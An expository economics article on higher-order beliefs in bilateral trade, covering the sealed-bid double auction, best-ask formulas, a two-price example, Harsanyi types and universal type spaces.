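# Higher-order beliefs in bilateral trade: why a seller's best offer can depend on what the seller believes the buyer believes

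## What happens when a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time?

A higher-order belief is a belief about what somebody else believes. Such beliefs matter when people have to guess each other's decisions, and bilateral trade is one of the smallest settings where this happens. A seller owns an object that a buyer might want, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. If they name their prices at the same time, each one's best price depends on the price they expect the other to name.

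Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) introduced the analysis of this game in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. In their model, the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer, and the two offers together determine whether the object is sold and at what price. Economists call this a double auction because both sides name prices, although with one trader on each side it is a form of bargaining, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* point out. *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* gives an example of the same problem inside a firm, where a company must set a price for goods that one division supplies to another and the two divisions have unequal information about the supplier's costs and the customer's benefits.

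### The rules and the payoffs

The seller has a cost, C, the lowest price at which she gains from selling. It may be what she spends to make the object or what keeping it is worth to her. The buyer has a value, V, the highest price at which he gains from buying. Each trader knows their own number but not the other's.

The seller names an ask, a, and the buyer simultaneously names a bid, b. If b is at least a, they trade at the price

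αa + (1 − α)b,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the rules fix in advance. If the bid is below the ask, the seller keeps the object and no money changes hands. This notation largely follows Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, though Li's draft prints the trading condition the wrong way round: trade requires b ≥ a. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, put their weight k on the bid instead of the ask, so their k is 1 − α. At α = 1 the ask is the price, and at α = 1/2 the price lies halfway between the two offers. From here on α is 1/2 unless the text states another value.

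When the traders deal at a price p, the seller's payoff is p − C and the buyer's is V − p. Without a trade, both payoffs are zero. Suppose all costs and values lie between 0 and 1, with C = 0.25 and V = 0.9. If the seller asks 0.5 and the buyer bids 0.7, they trade at 0.6, so the seller gains 0.35 and the buyer gains 0.30. Together they gain 0.65, which is V − C, and any other price would divide the same total differently. But if the seller asks 0.6 and the buyer bids 0.55, there is no trade and the whole 0.65 is lost. Each trader can therefore use an offer to move the price in their favour, but the offer also helps to determine whether they trade at all.

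### What the traders know

A trader who is unsure of the other's offer can maximise only the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A seller who thinks she has a 40 percent chance of gaining 0.3 and otherwise gains nothing has an expected payoff of 0.12. Using this average as the goal assumes that the traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average gain and not about how widely the possible gains vary. Crawford (2015) states this assumption outright in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, and it is standard in this literature.

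A trader's first-order belief is the set of probabilities that he or she attaches to the other's cost or value. The seller might think, for instance, that the buyer's value V is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2018) distinguish this belief from a belief about what the other trader will do. The distinction matters here because the seller needs probabilities for the buyer's bid to choose her ask. Her first-order belief gives her only probabilities for V, and the buyer may not bid his value.

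C and V are private, but the rules, including the weight α, are common knowledge, which means that both traders know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Announcing the rules to both traders in the same room would make them common knowledge, but sending each trader the same private letter would not, because neither would know whether the other had received it. In Li's account of the game, it is also common knowledge that both traders are rational, meaning that each makes an offer with the highest expected payoff.

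### Why no single ask is always best

An offer is dominant if it is best whatever the other trader does. An offer is dominated if another offer never does worse and sometimes does better. A trader with a dominant offer could ignore the other trader, so we should check whether the double auction provides one.

Dominance rules out some offers. Suppose the seller's cost C is 0.25, and compare an ask of 0.15 with an ask of 0.25. If the bid is below 0.15, neither ask leads to a sale. If the bid is at least 0.15 but below 0.25, only the lower ask leads to a sale, and the seller loses money on it. If the bid is 0.25 or more, both asks lead to a sale, but the lower one brings in 0.05 less because lowering the ask lowers the price by half as much. The ask of 0.15 is therefore dominated, as is every other ask below cost. By the same reasoning, every bid above the buyer's value V is dominated.

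Dominance does not tell the seller how far above her cost to ask. Suppose she could see the bid before naming her ask. If the bid were below her cost, she would ask for more than the bid and keep the object. If it covered her cost, she would match it exactly, as Li notes. Raising her ask towards the bid raises the price by half as much, but asking for more than the bid loses the sale. With C at 0.25 and a bid of 0.5, an ask of 0.4 earns her 0.20, an ask of 0.5 earns 0.25, and an ask of 0.51 earns nothing. Against a bid of 0.7, her best ask is 0.7, which earns 0.45. She has no dominant ask, because no single ask is best against both bids. Asks between her cost and the highest possible bid are not dominated either, because each is the best reply to a bid equal to it. Similarly, if the buyer could see the ask, he would match it whenever it did not exceed his value.

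A seller who asks 0.1 less than the bid still sells and gives up 0.05, but one who asks more than the bid, whether by 0.1 or 0.01, gives up the entire gain from the sale. Börgers and Li describe her ideal ask, when the bid is above her cost, as one as close as possible to the bid without exceeding it. Since she cannot see the bid, her best ask depends on how likely she thinks each bid is.

### Price against sales

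Suppose the seller, whose cost is still 0.25, expects a bid of either 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. If she asks 0.5, she sells in both cases, at 0.5 or 0.6, and gains 0.25 or 0.35, an average of 0.30. If she asks 0.7, she sells only to the higher bid and gains 0.45 half of the time, an average of 0.225, so 0.5 is the better ask. With the same cost and rules, 0.7 becomes the better ask once she believes the probability of the higher bid is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

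The seller needs to consider each possible bid and its probability, not just the average bid. With the two bids equally likely, the average is 0.6. An ask of 0.6 sells only to the higher bid, at a price of 0.65, so its expected payoff is 0.20, which is worse than that of either of the other asks. MIT OpenCourseWare gives students the general warning that a reply to the other player's average action is sure to be right only when that action affects the payoff linearly. Here the payoff drops to zero as soon as the bid falls short of the ask.

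Now suppose the bid is uniformly distributed, meaning that it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. The range has width w, and its top is B, the highest bid the seller expects. Suppose also that she raises her ask by a very small amount Δ, from a to a + Δ.

If the bid is still high enough for the sale to go through, the increase raises the price by Δ/2. This happens with probability (B − a)/w, so the seller's expected gain from the higher price is Δ(B − a)/(2w).

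The increase hurts her when the bid falls between the old ask and the new one, because she loses a sale she would have made. This happens with probability Δ/w. Since the increase is small, such a bid is almost equal to the old ask, so the price would have been about a, and the lost sale was worth a − C to her. Her expected loss is Δ(a − C)/w.

Below the best ask the gain is larger than the loss, and above it the loss is larger. At the best ask they are equal, and both Δ and w cancel:

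(B − a)/2 = a − C, and so a = (2C + B)/3.

If C = 0.25 and the seller expects bids spread uniformly between 0 and B = 0.75, the best ask is 1.25/3, or about 0.417. The table compares it with other asks.

| Ask | Chance of a sale | Average price if she sells | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.375 | 0.083 |
| 0.35 | 53% | 0.450 | 0.107 |
| 0.417 | 44% | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 0.563 | 0.104 |
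| 0.60 | 20% | 0.638 | 0.078 |

An honest ask, equal to the seller's cost, sells more often than the best ask but earns a quarter less. The formula sets the best ask at her cost plus a third of the difference between that cost and the highest bid she expects. A small error in the ask lowers her expected payoff only slightly. For example, asking 0.50 instead of 0.417 lowers it by about 6 percent.

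The buyer faces the same trade-off in reverse. Let him expect asks spread uniformly upward from a lowest ask, A. If he raises his bid slightly, he pays half of the increase in every trade that would have happened anyway, and he picks up a few new trades worth V − b each. The two effects balance when V − b = (b − A)/2, which gives

b = (2V + A)/3.

A buyer with V = 0.75 who expects asks from 0.25 upward should bid about 0.583, which is his value minus a third of the distance between it and the lowest ask. If he meets the seller who asks 0.417, they trade at 0.5. A buyer with the same expectation and a value of 0.45 would bid 0.383, and he and the seller would not trade even though the object is worth 0.20 more to him than to her. MIT OpenCourseWare derives both formulas with calculus while finding an equilibrium of the game, a pair of offer rules that are best replies to each other.

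Each formula holds only when the offer it gives falls inside the uniform range. Consider a seller with a cost of 0.05 who expects bids between 0.4 and 0.7. The formula gives her an ask of 0.267, but she can raise it to 0.4 without losing any sales, and 0.4 is her best ask. At the other end, a seller whose cost is B or more expects no profitable sale, so all asks that prevent a trade are equally good. Crawford has bids that run up to 2/3 and lets a seller whose cost is 2/3 or more ask her cost.

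The mark-up depends on the ask's weight in the price rule. If the ask counts for α of the price, the same balancing argument gives a best ask of (C + αB)/(1 + α). This equals C when α is 0, because the ask then has no influence on the price, and it rises with α. A different spread of bids changes the formula but not the trade-off. When the ask counts for half the price, the seller weighs half the probability that the bid is at least a against the margin a − C multiplied by the probability density of bids at a, which measures how closely bids cluster there. Raising her ask is riskier the more bids she thinks lie just above it.

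The seller knows her cost and the rules, but she has to rely on a belief about B, the highest bid the buyer might make. When B changes, her best ask changes by a third as much. Crawford calculates that a seller with a cost of 0.25 does best to ask 0.5 if she believes bids run up to 1, and about 0.389 if she believes they run up to 2/3. Two sellers with the same object and the same cost can therefore both calculate correctly and still ask different prices, because they hold different beliefs about the bids.

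The seller cannot work out the highest bid, B, from her first-order belief about the buyer's value alone. Even if she is certain that no buyer values the object at more than 1, a buyer with a value of 1 will bid less than 1. By his formula, he bids 0.75 if he expects asks to start at 0.25, and 0.8 if he expects them to start at 0.4. To predict B, she therefore also needs a belief about where he expects asks to start.

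## Why does the best ask depend on what the buyer is believed to believe?

With values of up to 1 and the same uniform beliefs as before, a seller with a cost of 0.25 should ask 0.417 if she thinks the buyer expects asks to start at 0.25, and 0.433 if she thinks he expects them to start at 0.4. The two cases differ only in what she believes he expects.

The buyer cannot see the seller's ask, just as she cannot see his bid. So he too has to predict her ask, which depends partly on what bid she expects from him.

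### The regress

Li traces the ask back through the beliefs behind it, on the assumption that both traders' rationality is common knowledge:

1. The seller's best ask depends on the bids she expects.
2. She knows that the buyer is rational, so the bids she expects depend on what she believes about his value V and about the asks he expects.
3. He knows that she is rational, so the asks he expects depend on what he believes about her cost C and about the bids she expects.
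4. The bids he thinks she expects depend on what he thinks she believes about V and about the asks he expects.

Step 4 is step 2 again with two more layers of belief around it, so the list has no last step.

The seller's first-order belief is about V, the buyer's value. Her second-order belief is what she believes the buyer believes about C, her cost, and her third-order belief is what she believes he believes she believes about V. Her odd-order beliefs are therefore about his value, and her even-order beliefs are about her own cost. She knows her cost, but the buyer may not, and his bid depends on what he believes it is.

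Börgers and Li also conclude that potentially infinitely many layers of belief matter in the double auction, including beliefs about rationality. The seller has to consider whether the buyer is rational and whether he thinks she is, because a buyer who thought she picked her ask at random would have no reason to think about her cost.

The problem also arises outside trade, and it was known before the analysis of the double auction. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, described an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" in any two-person game whose players do not know each other's payoffs. In his example, two firms compete on price. Each has some information about the other's costs and financial resources, but neither knows how much the other knows about its own. Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason the theory of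 such games had made so little progress.

He also pointed out that the beliefs become more complicated at each order. A first-order belief assigns probabilities to the other player's possible payoffs. A second-order belief assigns probabilities to the other player's possible first-order beliefs, each of which is a set of probabilities. The number of beliefs also grows with the number of players. With eleven players, each needs ten first-order beliefs and a hundred second-order ones.

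Higher-order beliefs can therefore enter the seller's calculation, but they may not change the result much. In the opening example, a 0.15 increase in the lowest ask the buyer expects raised the seller's best ask by less than 0.02, and a seller might reasonably ignore a correction of that size.

### A game with two prices

In the two-price game, an invented example, higher-order beliefs can change the best ask. The game is a double auction in which each trader may offer only 40 or 80. The seller's cost C is either 20 or 60, and the buyer's value V is either 60 or 100. If they trade, the price is halfway between the two offers, as before.

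| Ask | Bid | Result | Seller's payoff if C = 20 | Seller's payoff if C = 60 | Buyer's payoff if V = 60 | Buyer's payoff if V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | Trade at 40 | 20 | −20 | 20 | 60 |
| 40 | 80 | Trade at 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 80 | 40 | No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | Trade at 80 | 60 | 20 | −20 | 20 |

For a seller with a cost of 60, asking 80 is dominant, meaning it is her best offer whatever the buyer bids. If the bid is 40, she avoids a loss of 20, and if the bid is 80, she earns 20 instead of nothing. By the same reasoning, bidding 40 is dominant for a buyer with a value of 60.

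A seller with a cost of 20 has no dominant ask. If the bid is 40, she earns 20 by asking 40 and nothing by asking 80. If the bid is 80, she earns 40 by asking 40 and 60 by asking 80. Matching the bid is worth 20 more to her in either event, so she should ask whichever price she thinks is the more likely bid. To confirm this, let q be the probability she gives to a bid of 80. Asking 80 earns her 60q on average, and asking 40 earns her

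20(1 − q) + 40q = 20 + 20q.

The first amount is larger when q is above 1/2.

A buyer with a value of 100 is in the same position. If r is the probability he gives to an ask of 80, bidding 80 earns him 40 − 20r on average and bidding 40 earns him 60 − 60r. He should bid 80 when r is above 1/2 and 40 when it is below.

Some low-cost sellers can choose the best ask from their first-order belief alone. If a seller with a cost of 20 thinks that V is probably 60, she knows that the bid will probably be 40, and she should ask 40 whatever else she believes. But her first-order belief is not enough if she is sure that V is 100. Börgers and Li define a belief about bids as compatible with a belief about values if it divides the probability of each value only among the bids that are not dominated at that value. Neither bid is dominated for a buyer with a value of 100, so the seller can give a bid of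 80 any probability from 0 to 1, and no single ask is best for all of these probabilities.

### Three sellers who know the same facts

Three sellers each have a cost of 20 and are sure that V is 100. They differ only in what they believe about the buyer's beliefs. In all three cases, it is common knowledge that the traders are rational.

In case 1, the seller is sure that the buyer is sure that C is 60. Perhaps her cost used to be 60, and she knows that he has seen only her old accounts. He therefore expects her to ask 80, as a high-cost seller would. Since his value is 100, he bids 80, and so she should ask 80.

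In case 2, the buyer has seen the new accounts and is sure that C is 20. He has also told the seller that the object is worth only 60 to him, and he is sure that she believed him. In fact, she has found out that V is 100, and she knows that he thinks his lie worked. He therefore expects her to anticipate a low-value buyer's bid of 40 and to ask 40. So he bids 40, and she should ask 40. Although she does not believe the lie, it halves the price because he thinks she does.

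In case 3, the buyer has again seen the new accounts and is sure that C is 20, but he has discovered that the seller knows his true value. He is also sure that she thinks he has seen only the old accounts. The seller knows all of this. So he thinks she expects to face a buyer with a value of 100 who is sure that her cost is 60. Such a buyer would bid 80, so he expects her to ask 80. He therefore bids 80 and she should ask 80, which means the old accounts raise the price even though he no longer believes them.

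The sellers in cases 2 and 3 have the same first-order and second-order beliefs. Both are sure that V is 100 and that the buyer is sure that C is 20. They should still ask different prices, and a seller who used the other's ask would earn 20 less.

The next table lists what each seller is sure of at each order, and adds a fourth seller whose beliefs go one step further. A dash marks a belief that doesn't affect the ask.

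| | Order 1: V | Order 2: C | Order 3: V | Order 4: C | Order 5: V | Best ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 100 | 60 | – | – | – | 80 |
| Case 2 | 100 | 20 | 60 | – | – | 40 |
| Case 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 60 | – | 80 |
| Case 4 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The reasoning in each row ends at the first 60, because a trader with that cost or value has a dominant offer. Every trader before that point has a cost of 20 or a value of 100 and matches the offer he or she expects, so the seller's best ask equals that dominant offer. She should ask 80 if the first 60 is a cost, which appears at an even order, and 40 if it is a value, which appears at an odd order.

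The rule holds however far along the row the first 60 appears. For any order n, a seller whose first 60 appears at order n and a seller whose first 60 appears at order n + 1 have the same beliefs at every order before n. But one of the numbers n and n + 1 is even and the other is odd, so one seller should ask 40 and the other 80. So no fixed number of orders is enough to find the best ask for every seller. The wrong ask costs the seller 20 whether the difference lies at the third order or the thirtieth. The traders must also be confident in each other's rationality to the same depth.

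Mistaken higher-order beliefs can also prevent a trade between two people who are each correctly sure of the other's number. Suppose the seller has the beliefs in case 3 and asks 80. She is right that the buyer knows her cost is 20, but she wrongly thinks he has discovered that she knows his value. He still thinks she believed his lie, so he bids 40. They don't trade, and they lose the 80 they could have gained between them.

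### Beliefs short of certainty

At each step of the example, a probability above one half is enough. This matters because real traders are seldom sure of what others believe.

Consider the seller of case 3 again, with every certainty about beliefs replaced by a probability of 60 percent. The reasoning starts with the last trader in the chain:

- A buyer with a value of 100 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that C is 60. An ask of 80 is therefore more likely than not, and he bids 80.
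- A seller with a cost of 20 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she faces that buyer, so she asks 80.
- A buyer with a value of 100 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he faces that seller, so he bids 80.
- The actual seller thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she faces this last buyer, so she asks 80.

Even if every other buyer she might face bids 40, asking 80 earns her an average of 36, and asking 40 earns her 32.

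Each trader only has to decide which of two offers is more likely, so it does not matter that the four probabilities multiply to only 13 percent. If a 60 percent belief leads a trader to offer 80, the trader offers exactly 80, not some mixture of 80 and 40, so the doubt at that step does not carry over to the next.

The threshold of one half depends on the numbers in the game. For a seller with a cost of 20, asking 80 gains 20 if the bid is 80 and loses 20 if it is 40, so the gain and loss balance when the two bids are equally likely. A seller with a cost of 30 would still gain 20 if the bid is 80 but would lose only 10 if it is 40, so she should ask 80 whenever the probability of a bid of 80 exceeds one third.

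### When both numbers are common knowledge

The traders could not avoid this problem by revealing their numbers. Suppose they learn together that C is 20 and V is 100. Then 60 does not appear in their beliefs at any order, so the chain of reasoning never reaches a trader with a dominant offer.

The seller can justify an ask of 80 by expecting a bid of 80. She can justify that expectation by supposing that the buyer expects an ask of 80, which he can justify by supposing that she expects a bid of 80, and so on. The same reasoning supports an ask of 40 if 40 replaces 80 throughout. Neither line of reasoning contains a mistake about C, V or either player's rationality. Game theorists call an offer rationalizable if it is consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality, and both asks are rationalizable in this game.

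Common knowledge therefore doesn't determine a single best ask, but even a very long chain that ends does. If a seller's first 60 appears at order 1,000, her beliefs match common knowledge at the first 999 orders, but her only best ask is 80. If it appears at order 1,001, her only best ask is 40.

More outcomes are possible when the traders can name any price. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2005), in *Mixed Equilibria in Simultaneous-Offers Bargaining*, study the double auction with a publicly known cost and value. They note that the traders are in equilibrium whenever both name the same price between the cost and the value. If the cost is 20 and the value is 100, both could name 35 or both could name 90. In either case, a seller who asked for more would lose the sale, and one who asked for less would lower the price.

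Bertomeu and Cheynel argue that predicting one particular price of this kind presupposes that the traders play repeatedly or agree beforehand on a price that stands out. In a brief encounter, a trader may not know what the other will accept. They therefore also examine equilibria in which each trader meets someone from a population whose members have settled on different offers. In the two-price game with C at 20 and V at 100, such an equilibrium arises when half of the sellers ask 40 and half ask 80, and the buyers' bids are split the same way. Nobody can gain by changing their offer. But in a quarter of all meetings an ask of 80 meets a bid of 40, so the two don't trade and lose a gain of 80 that both knew was available. On average each trader earns 30, so a pair gets 60 of the possible 80.

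### Why not form a belief about the bids directly?

In the two-price game, the seller does all this reasoning to find out whether a bid of 80 is more likely than a bid of 40. If she already has a probability for each bid, she can compare her two expected payoffs and ignore everything the buyer believes. One could therefore object that the regress is unnecessary.

The objection belongs to a wider dispute about game theory. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, proposed analysing games using subjective probabilities, which express a person's own degrees of belief. *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) sets out their argument that a player should maximise expected utility, given his or her own probabilities for the other players' moves. In their view, no standard of rationality prescribes how to arrive at those probabilities.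 Whether the other players are rational, whether they think the player is rational, and what they want are all empirical questions.

Harsanyi objected in his reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), that this approach discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Even when they are not completely rational, he argued, game theory can help a player form reasonable expectations about the others.

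The two-price game suggests that each side is right about different situations. If a seller thinks there is a 70 percent chance that V is 60 and knows that the buyer is rational, she cannot consistently give a bid of 40 a probability below 70 percent. In cases 1 to 3, the buyer's rationality and the seller's beliefs about his beliefs fully determine the bid, so a seller who ignored them could easily choose the wrong ask. But when C = 20 and V = 100 are common knowledge, rationality rules out neither bid, and the seller must get her probabilities elsewhere, as Kadane and Larkey maintain. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a comment on the exchange that focuses on bidding, recommends models that combine rational analysis of the situation with other influences on behaviour.

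A seller can use a record of past bids to predict what the buyer will bid. If her cost is 20, 70 of the last 100 buyers bid 80, and she has no reason to think the next buyer is different, she should ask 80. That earns her 42 on average, compared with 34 if she asks 40. She does not need to know why the buyers bid as they did.

Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, tested whether past experience can determine what people expect of each other. In their opening thought experiment, a person bargains many times over a sum of money and always receives 80 percent of it, because all the opponents are secretly working for the experimenter. You then bargain with this person once, and both of you know about those past successes. If each of you must write down a demand, and incompatible demands leave both of you with nothing, demanding more than 20 percent is very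 risky for you.

The experiment had 30 participants, in three groups of ten. In each game, two players divided a set of lottery tickets. One player could win $40 and the other $10, and each player's share of the tickets was his or her chance of winning. Both players named the share they wanted. If their demands were incompatible, each chose either to repeat the demand or to accept the other's offer.

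For the first 15 games, two of the three groups played against a computer while believing that their opponents were people. The program steered one group towards giving the $40 player 20 percent of the tickets and the $10 player 80 percent, which makes their expected winnings equal. It steered the other towards dividing the tickets equally. The third group played against each other from the start. Everyone then played ten more games against members of their own group, and before each game both players saw how the other had behaved in games 11 to 15.

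Although the games were identical, the groups continued to reach different agreements. In agreements reached during the last ten games, the $40 player received an average of 27.3 percent of the tickets in the group trained towards 20 percent, 49.7 percent in the group trained towards equal shares, and 43.2 percent in the untrained group. Roth and Schoumaker found no significant trend over the ten games, so the effect of the training did not wear off. Players who expected a certain division kept meeting opponents who expected it too. Each trained group failed to agree in 9 of its 50 games, and the untrained group failed in 15, but that difference was not statistically significant.

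The groups were small, and the bargaining rule was not a double auction, since the players had a second chance to give way. The experiment still supports the claim that the same game can have more than one stable outcome and that experience can determine which one players reach. It does not rule out that the players used higher-order beliefs. Besides having their own experience, they saw each other's records, and both knew this. A $10 player could therefore have demanded 80 percent because previous opponents had given way, or because the current opponent seemed to expect that demand. In the thought experiment, too, the other person's record matters partly because it shows what he or she expects you to do.

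A record of past bids also has to fit the present case. If the last 100 buyers bid 80 because they thought the seller's cost was 60, their bids are a poor guide to what the next buyer will do after seeing the new accounts. To correct for this, the seller has to know why the earlier buyers bid as they did and what the new buyer thinks she knows. The difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more in Kadane and Larkey's own approach than in conventional game theory.

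A seller who has no relevant record can guess the bid or try to derive it from the buyer's reasons. In the two-price game, her reasoning ends if it reaches a trader with a dominant offer. In a double auction that allows any price, a trader who has some prospect of a profitable deal has no dominant offer, so the reasoning has no such end. Harsanyi accepted that one could define the whole sequence of beliefs rigorously, but he expected any model built on it to be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

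## How can an endless chain of beliefs be written down?

Harsanyi replaced the full sequence of beliefs with a label, which he called a type. Later theorists defined the sequence itself, partly to check that his types leave nothing out.

### One order at a time

Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, sets out the definition for two players. In the two-price game, where V is 60 or 100 and C is 20 or 60, the seller's beliefs begin like this:

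- Her first-order belief is a probability distribution over V. One number describes it, the probability that V is 100.
- Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over V and the buyer's first-order belief. It gives probabilities to combinations such as "V is 100 and the buyer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that C is 60".
- Her third-order belief is a joint distribution over V, the buyer's first-order belief and his second-order belief.

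Each further order adds the buyer's belief of the order below. In symbols, let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions over a set X, let X₀ be the possible values and let Y₀ be the possible costs. Then define, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Yₖ₋₁) and Yₖ = Yₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁).

The seller's first-order belief μ₁ is a member of Δ(X₀), her second-order belief μ₂ is a member of Δ(X₁), and so on. Her belief hierarchy is the whole list (μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …). The buyer's hierarchy has the same form with costs and values exchanged.

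Even with only two possible costs and two possible values, no fixed, finite list of numbers can describe every second-order belief. The buyer's first-order belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so the seller's second-order belief may have to spread probability over a continuum of possible first-order beliefs for each value.

### Why the distributions are joint

The seller's beliefs about V and her beliefs about the buyer's beliefs have to be recorded jointly. The buyer's bid depends on both his value and his beliefs, so she needs to know how likely each combination of the two is.

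Suppose a seller whose cost C is 20 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the buyer's value V is 100. She also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the buyer has seen only her old accounts and is sure that C is 60. Otherwise, she thinks, he is sure that C is 20 and that she expects a low-value buyer, so he expects her to ask for 40. A bid of 80 then comes only from a buyer whose value is 100 and who has seen only the old accounts.

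If the buyers with a value of 100 are exactly the ones who have seen only the old accounts, the probability of a bid of 80 is 60 percent, so the seller should ask 80. If the buyer's value and information are independent, the separate percentages are the same, but the probability of a bid of 80 is only 36 percent. Asking 80 then earns 21.6 and asking 40 earns 27.2, so she should ask 40.

Siniscalchi gives another reason. Theorists often want to state that one player believes the other is rational, meaning that whatever action the other takes will be a best reply to the other's own beliefs. Separate probabilities for actions and beliefs cannot express this, because they do not show which beliefs go with which action.

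### Coherence

The second-order belief is joint, so it also contains probabilities for V, and these must agree with the first-order belief. If the seller's first-order belief gives V = 100 a probability of 70 percent, the probabilities of all combinations in her second-order belief that include V = 100 must add up to 70 percent. In general, the hierarchy must be coherent, meaning that removing the newest layer from the belief of order k leaves the belief of order k − 1.

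Without coherence, a seller would have several first-order beliefs at once, and Siniscalchi points out that it would be unclear which to use when checking whether she is rational. Her beliefs can be coherent without being true or resembling the buyer's. For example, the seller in case 2 of the two-price game is coherent, and so is the buyer who wrongly thinks she believed his lie.

The original papers use the word "consistency" in two senses. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, note that most of the literature uses it for this property, though Harsanyi had used it for something else. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, follow Harsanyi and use it for the existence of a common prior.

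### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi's alternative is to list the possible types of seller and buyer. Each seller type has a cost, each buyer type has a value, and every type has a probability distribution over the other trader's types. Each trader knows their own type but not the other's. A type space is the complete list for both traders.

Each trader's types are defined by beliefs about the other trader's types. This apparent circularity causes no difficulty in practice, because one can write the whole table at once. Three types are enough for case 1, in which the seller is sure that V is 100 and that the buyer is sure that C is 60.

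| Type | Cost or value | Certain of facing | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller K | C = 20 | Buyer P | 80 |
| Seller L | C = 60 | Buyer P | 80 |
| Buyer P | V = 100 | Seller L | 80 |

The actual seller is K. Seller L exists only in the buyer's mind: she is the high-cost seller he infers from the old accounts.

In Case 2, the buyer knows the true cost but thinks the seller believed his claim that his value was 60. Describing these beliefs requires four types.

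| Type | Cost or value | Certain of facing | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller M | C = 20 | Buyer Q | 40 |
| Buyer Q | V = 100 | Seller N | 40 |
| Seller N | C = 20 | Buyer R | 40 |
| Buyer R | V = 60 | Seller N | 40 |

The actual seller is M, and Q is the buyer she is sure she faces. N is the deceived seller whom Q imagines, and R is the low-value buyer Q pretended to be. To recover M's hierarchy, follow the entries from row to row:

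1. M is certain of facing Q, whose value is 100. Her first-order belief gives probability 1 to V = 100.
2. Q is certain of facing N, whose cost is 20. M's second-order belief gives probability 1 to the combination "V is 100, and the buyer is sure that C is 20".
3. N is certain of facing R, whose value is 60. M's third-order belief therefore adds one more certainty to that combination: the buyer is sure that C is 20 and that the seller is sure that V is 60.

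R is certain of facing N and N is certain of facing R, so from the third order onwards the hierarchy alternates forever between a value of 60 and a cost of 20. A type space has to include a belief for every type, so R needs one here, even though case 2 left it open and M's best ask does not depend on it.

When a type is uncertain, unrolling also involves adding probabilities. The seller's probability that V is 100 is the sum of the probabilities she gives to all buyer types with that value. In her second-order belief, the probability of each combination of a value and a first-order belief is the sum of the probabilities she gives to all buyer types that share both. Manea's lecture notes, *Bayesian Games*, give general formulas for these sums.

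Suppose Q is only 70 percent sure that he faces the deceived seller N and gives the other 30 percent to M, who knows the truth. This changes one row of the table. But in M's hierarchy, Q now thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he faces a seller who is certain she faces a buyer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he faces such a seller, and so on without end. M's best ask is still 40, because Q still thinks an ask of 40 is more likely than not.

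Hierarchies obtained in this way are always coherent, since every order comes from the same distribution over the other trader's types.

### A type space that contains every hierarchy

Every type has a hierarchy, but it isn't obvious that every hierarchy belongs to some type. If some hierarchies didn't, using types to analyse games would implicitly exclude them.

Mertens and Zamir proved that nothing is missing when the set of basic unknowns is compact, a condition that any finite list of costs and values satisfies, as does any range of numbers that includes its endpoints. For two players who are uncertain about the same set S, they constructed a set of types T that satisfies

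T = Δ(S × T),

up to a relabelling. Each type corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the basic unknowns and the other player's types, and each such distribution corresponds to a type. They built the set one order at a time, allowing only coherent beliefs at each order, and then took the limit. The result is the universal type space.

*Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (Brandenburger and Dekel 2023, a reprint of their 1993 paper) gives a simpler construction in two steps, which Siniscalchi describes in detail. The first step shows that a coherent hierarchy determines a single belief about the basic unknowns and the other player's entire hierarchy. This needs proof because each order of belief covers only finitely many layers. The proof uses Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a result from probability theory that gives conditions under which distributions over longer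 and longer lists all come from one distribution over an infinite list.

Even after this step, a seller with coherent beliefs can think that the buyer's beliefs might be incoherent, and no buyer type could represent those incoherent beliefs. The second step therefore keeps only the hierarchies in which coherence is common belief, meaning that the seller is certain that the buyer's beliefs are coherent, certain that he is certain that hers are, and so on. These hierarchies form a type space in which each hierarchy is a type.

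Brandenburger and Dekel's construction requires the basic unknowns to form a Polish space. Oyama (2015) explains in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, that Kolmogorov's theorem needs this condition. Finite sets and the real numbers meet the condition, so it excludes no ordinary model of trade.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. Heifetz and Samet constructed an unusual set of basic unknowns and a hierarchy over it that is coherent at every finite order, but no single probability distribution agrees with all the orders at once. So no type in any type space has that hierarchy. A universal type space still exists in their setting, but it does not include every coherent hierarchy.

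### What the choice of types still assumes

Under the usual conditions, then, types can represent any coherent beliefs a seller might have about V, about the buyer's beliefs and so on, provided that coherence is common belief. But the universal type space is enormous. Economists almost always work with a much smaller one, and the theorems do not show that this restriction is harmless.

A common simplification is to have one seller type for each cost and one buyer type for each value, which gives four types in the two-price game. The sellers in cases 1, 2 and 3 all have a cost of 20, so at most one of them can appear in such a type space. An economist who used it would predict the same ask for all three, although their best asks are not all the same.

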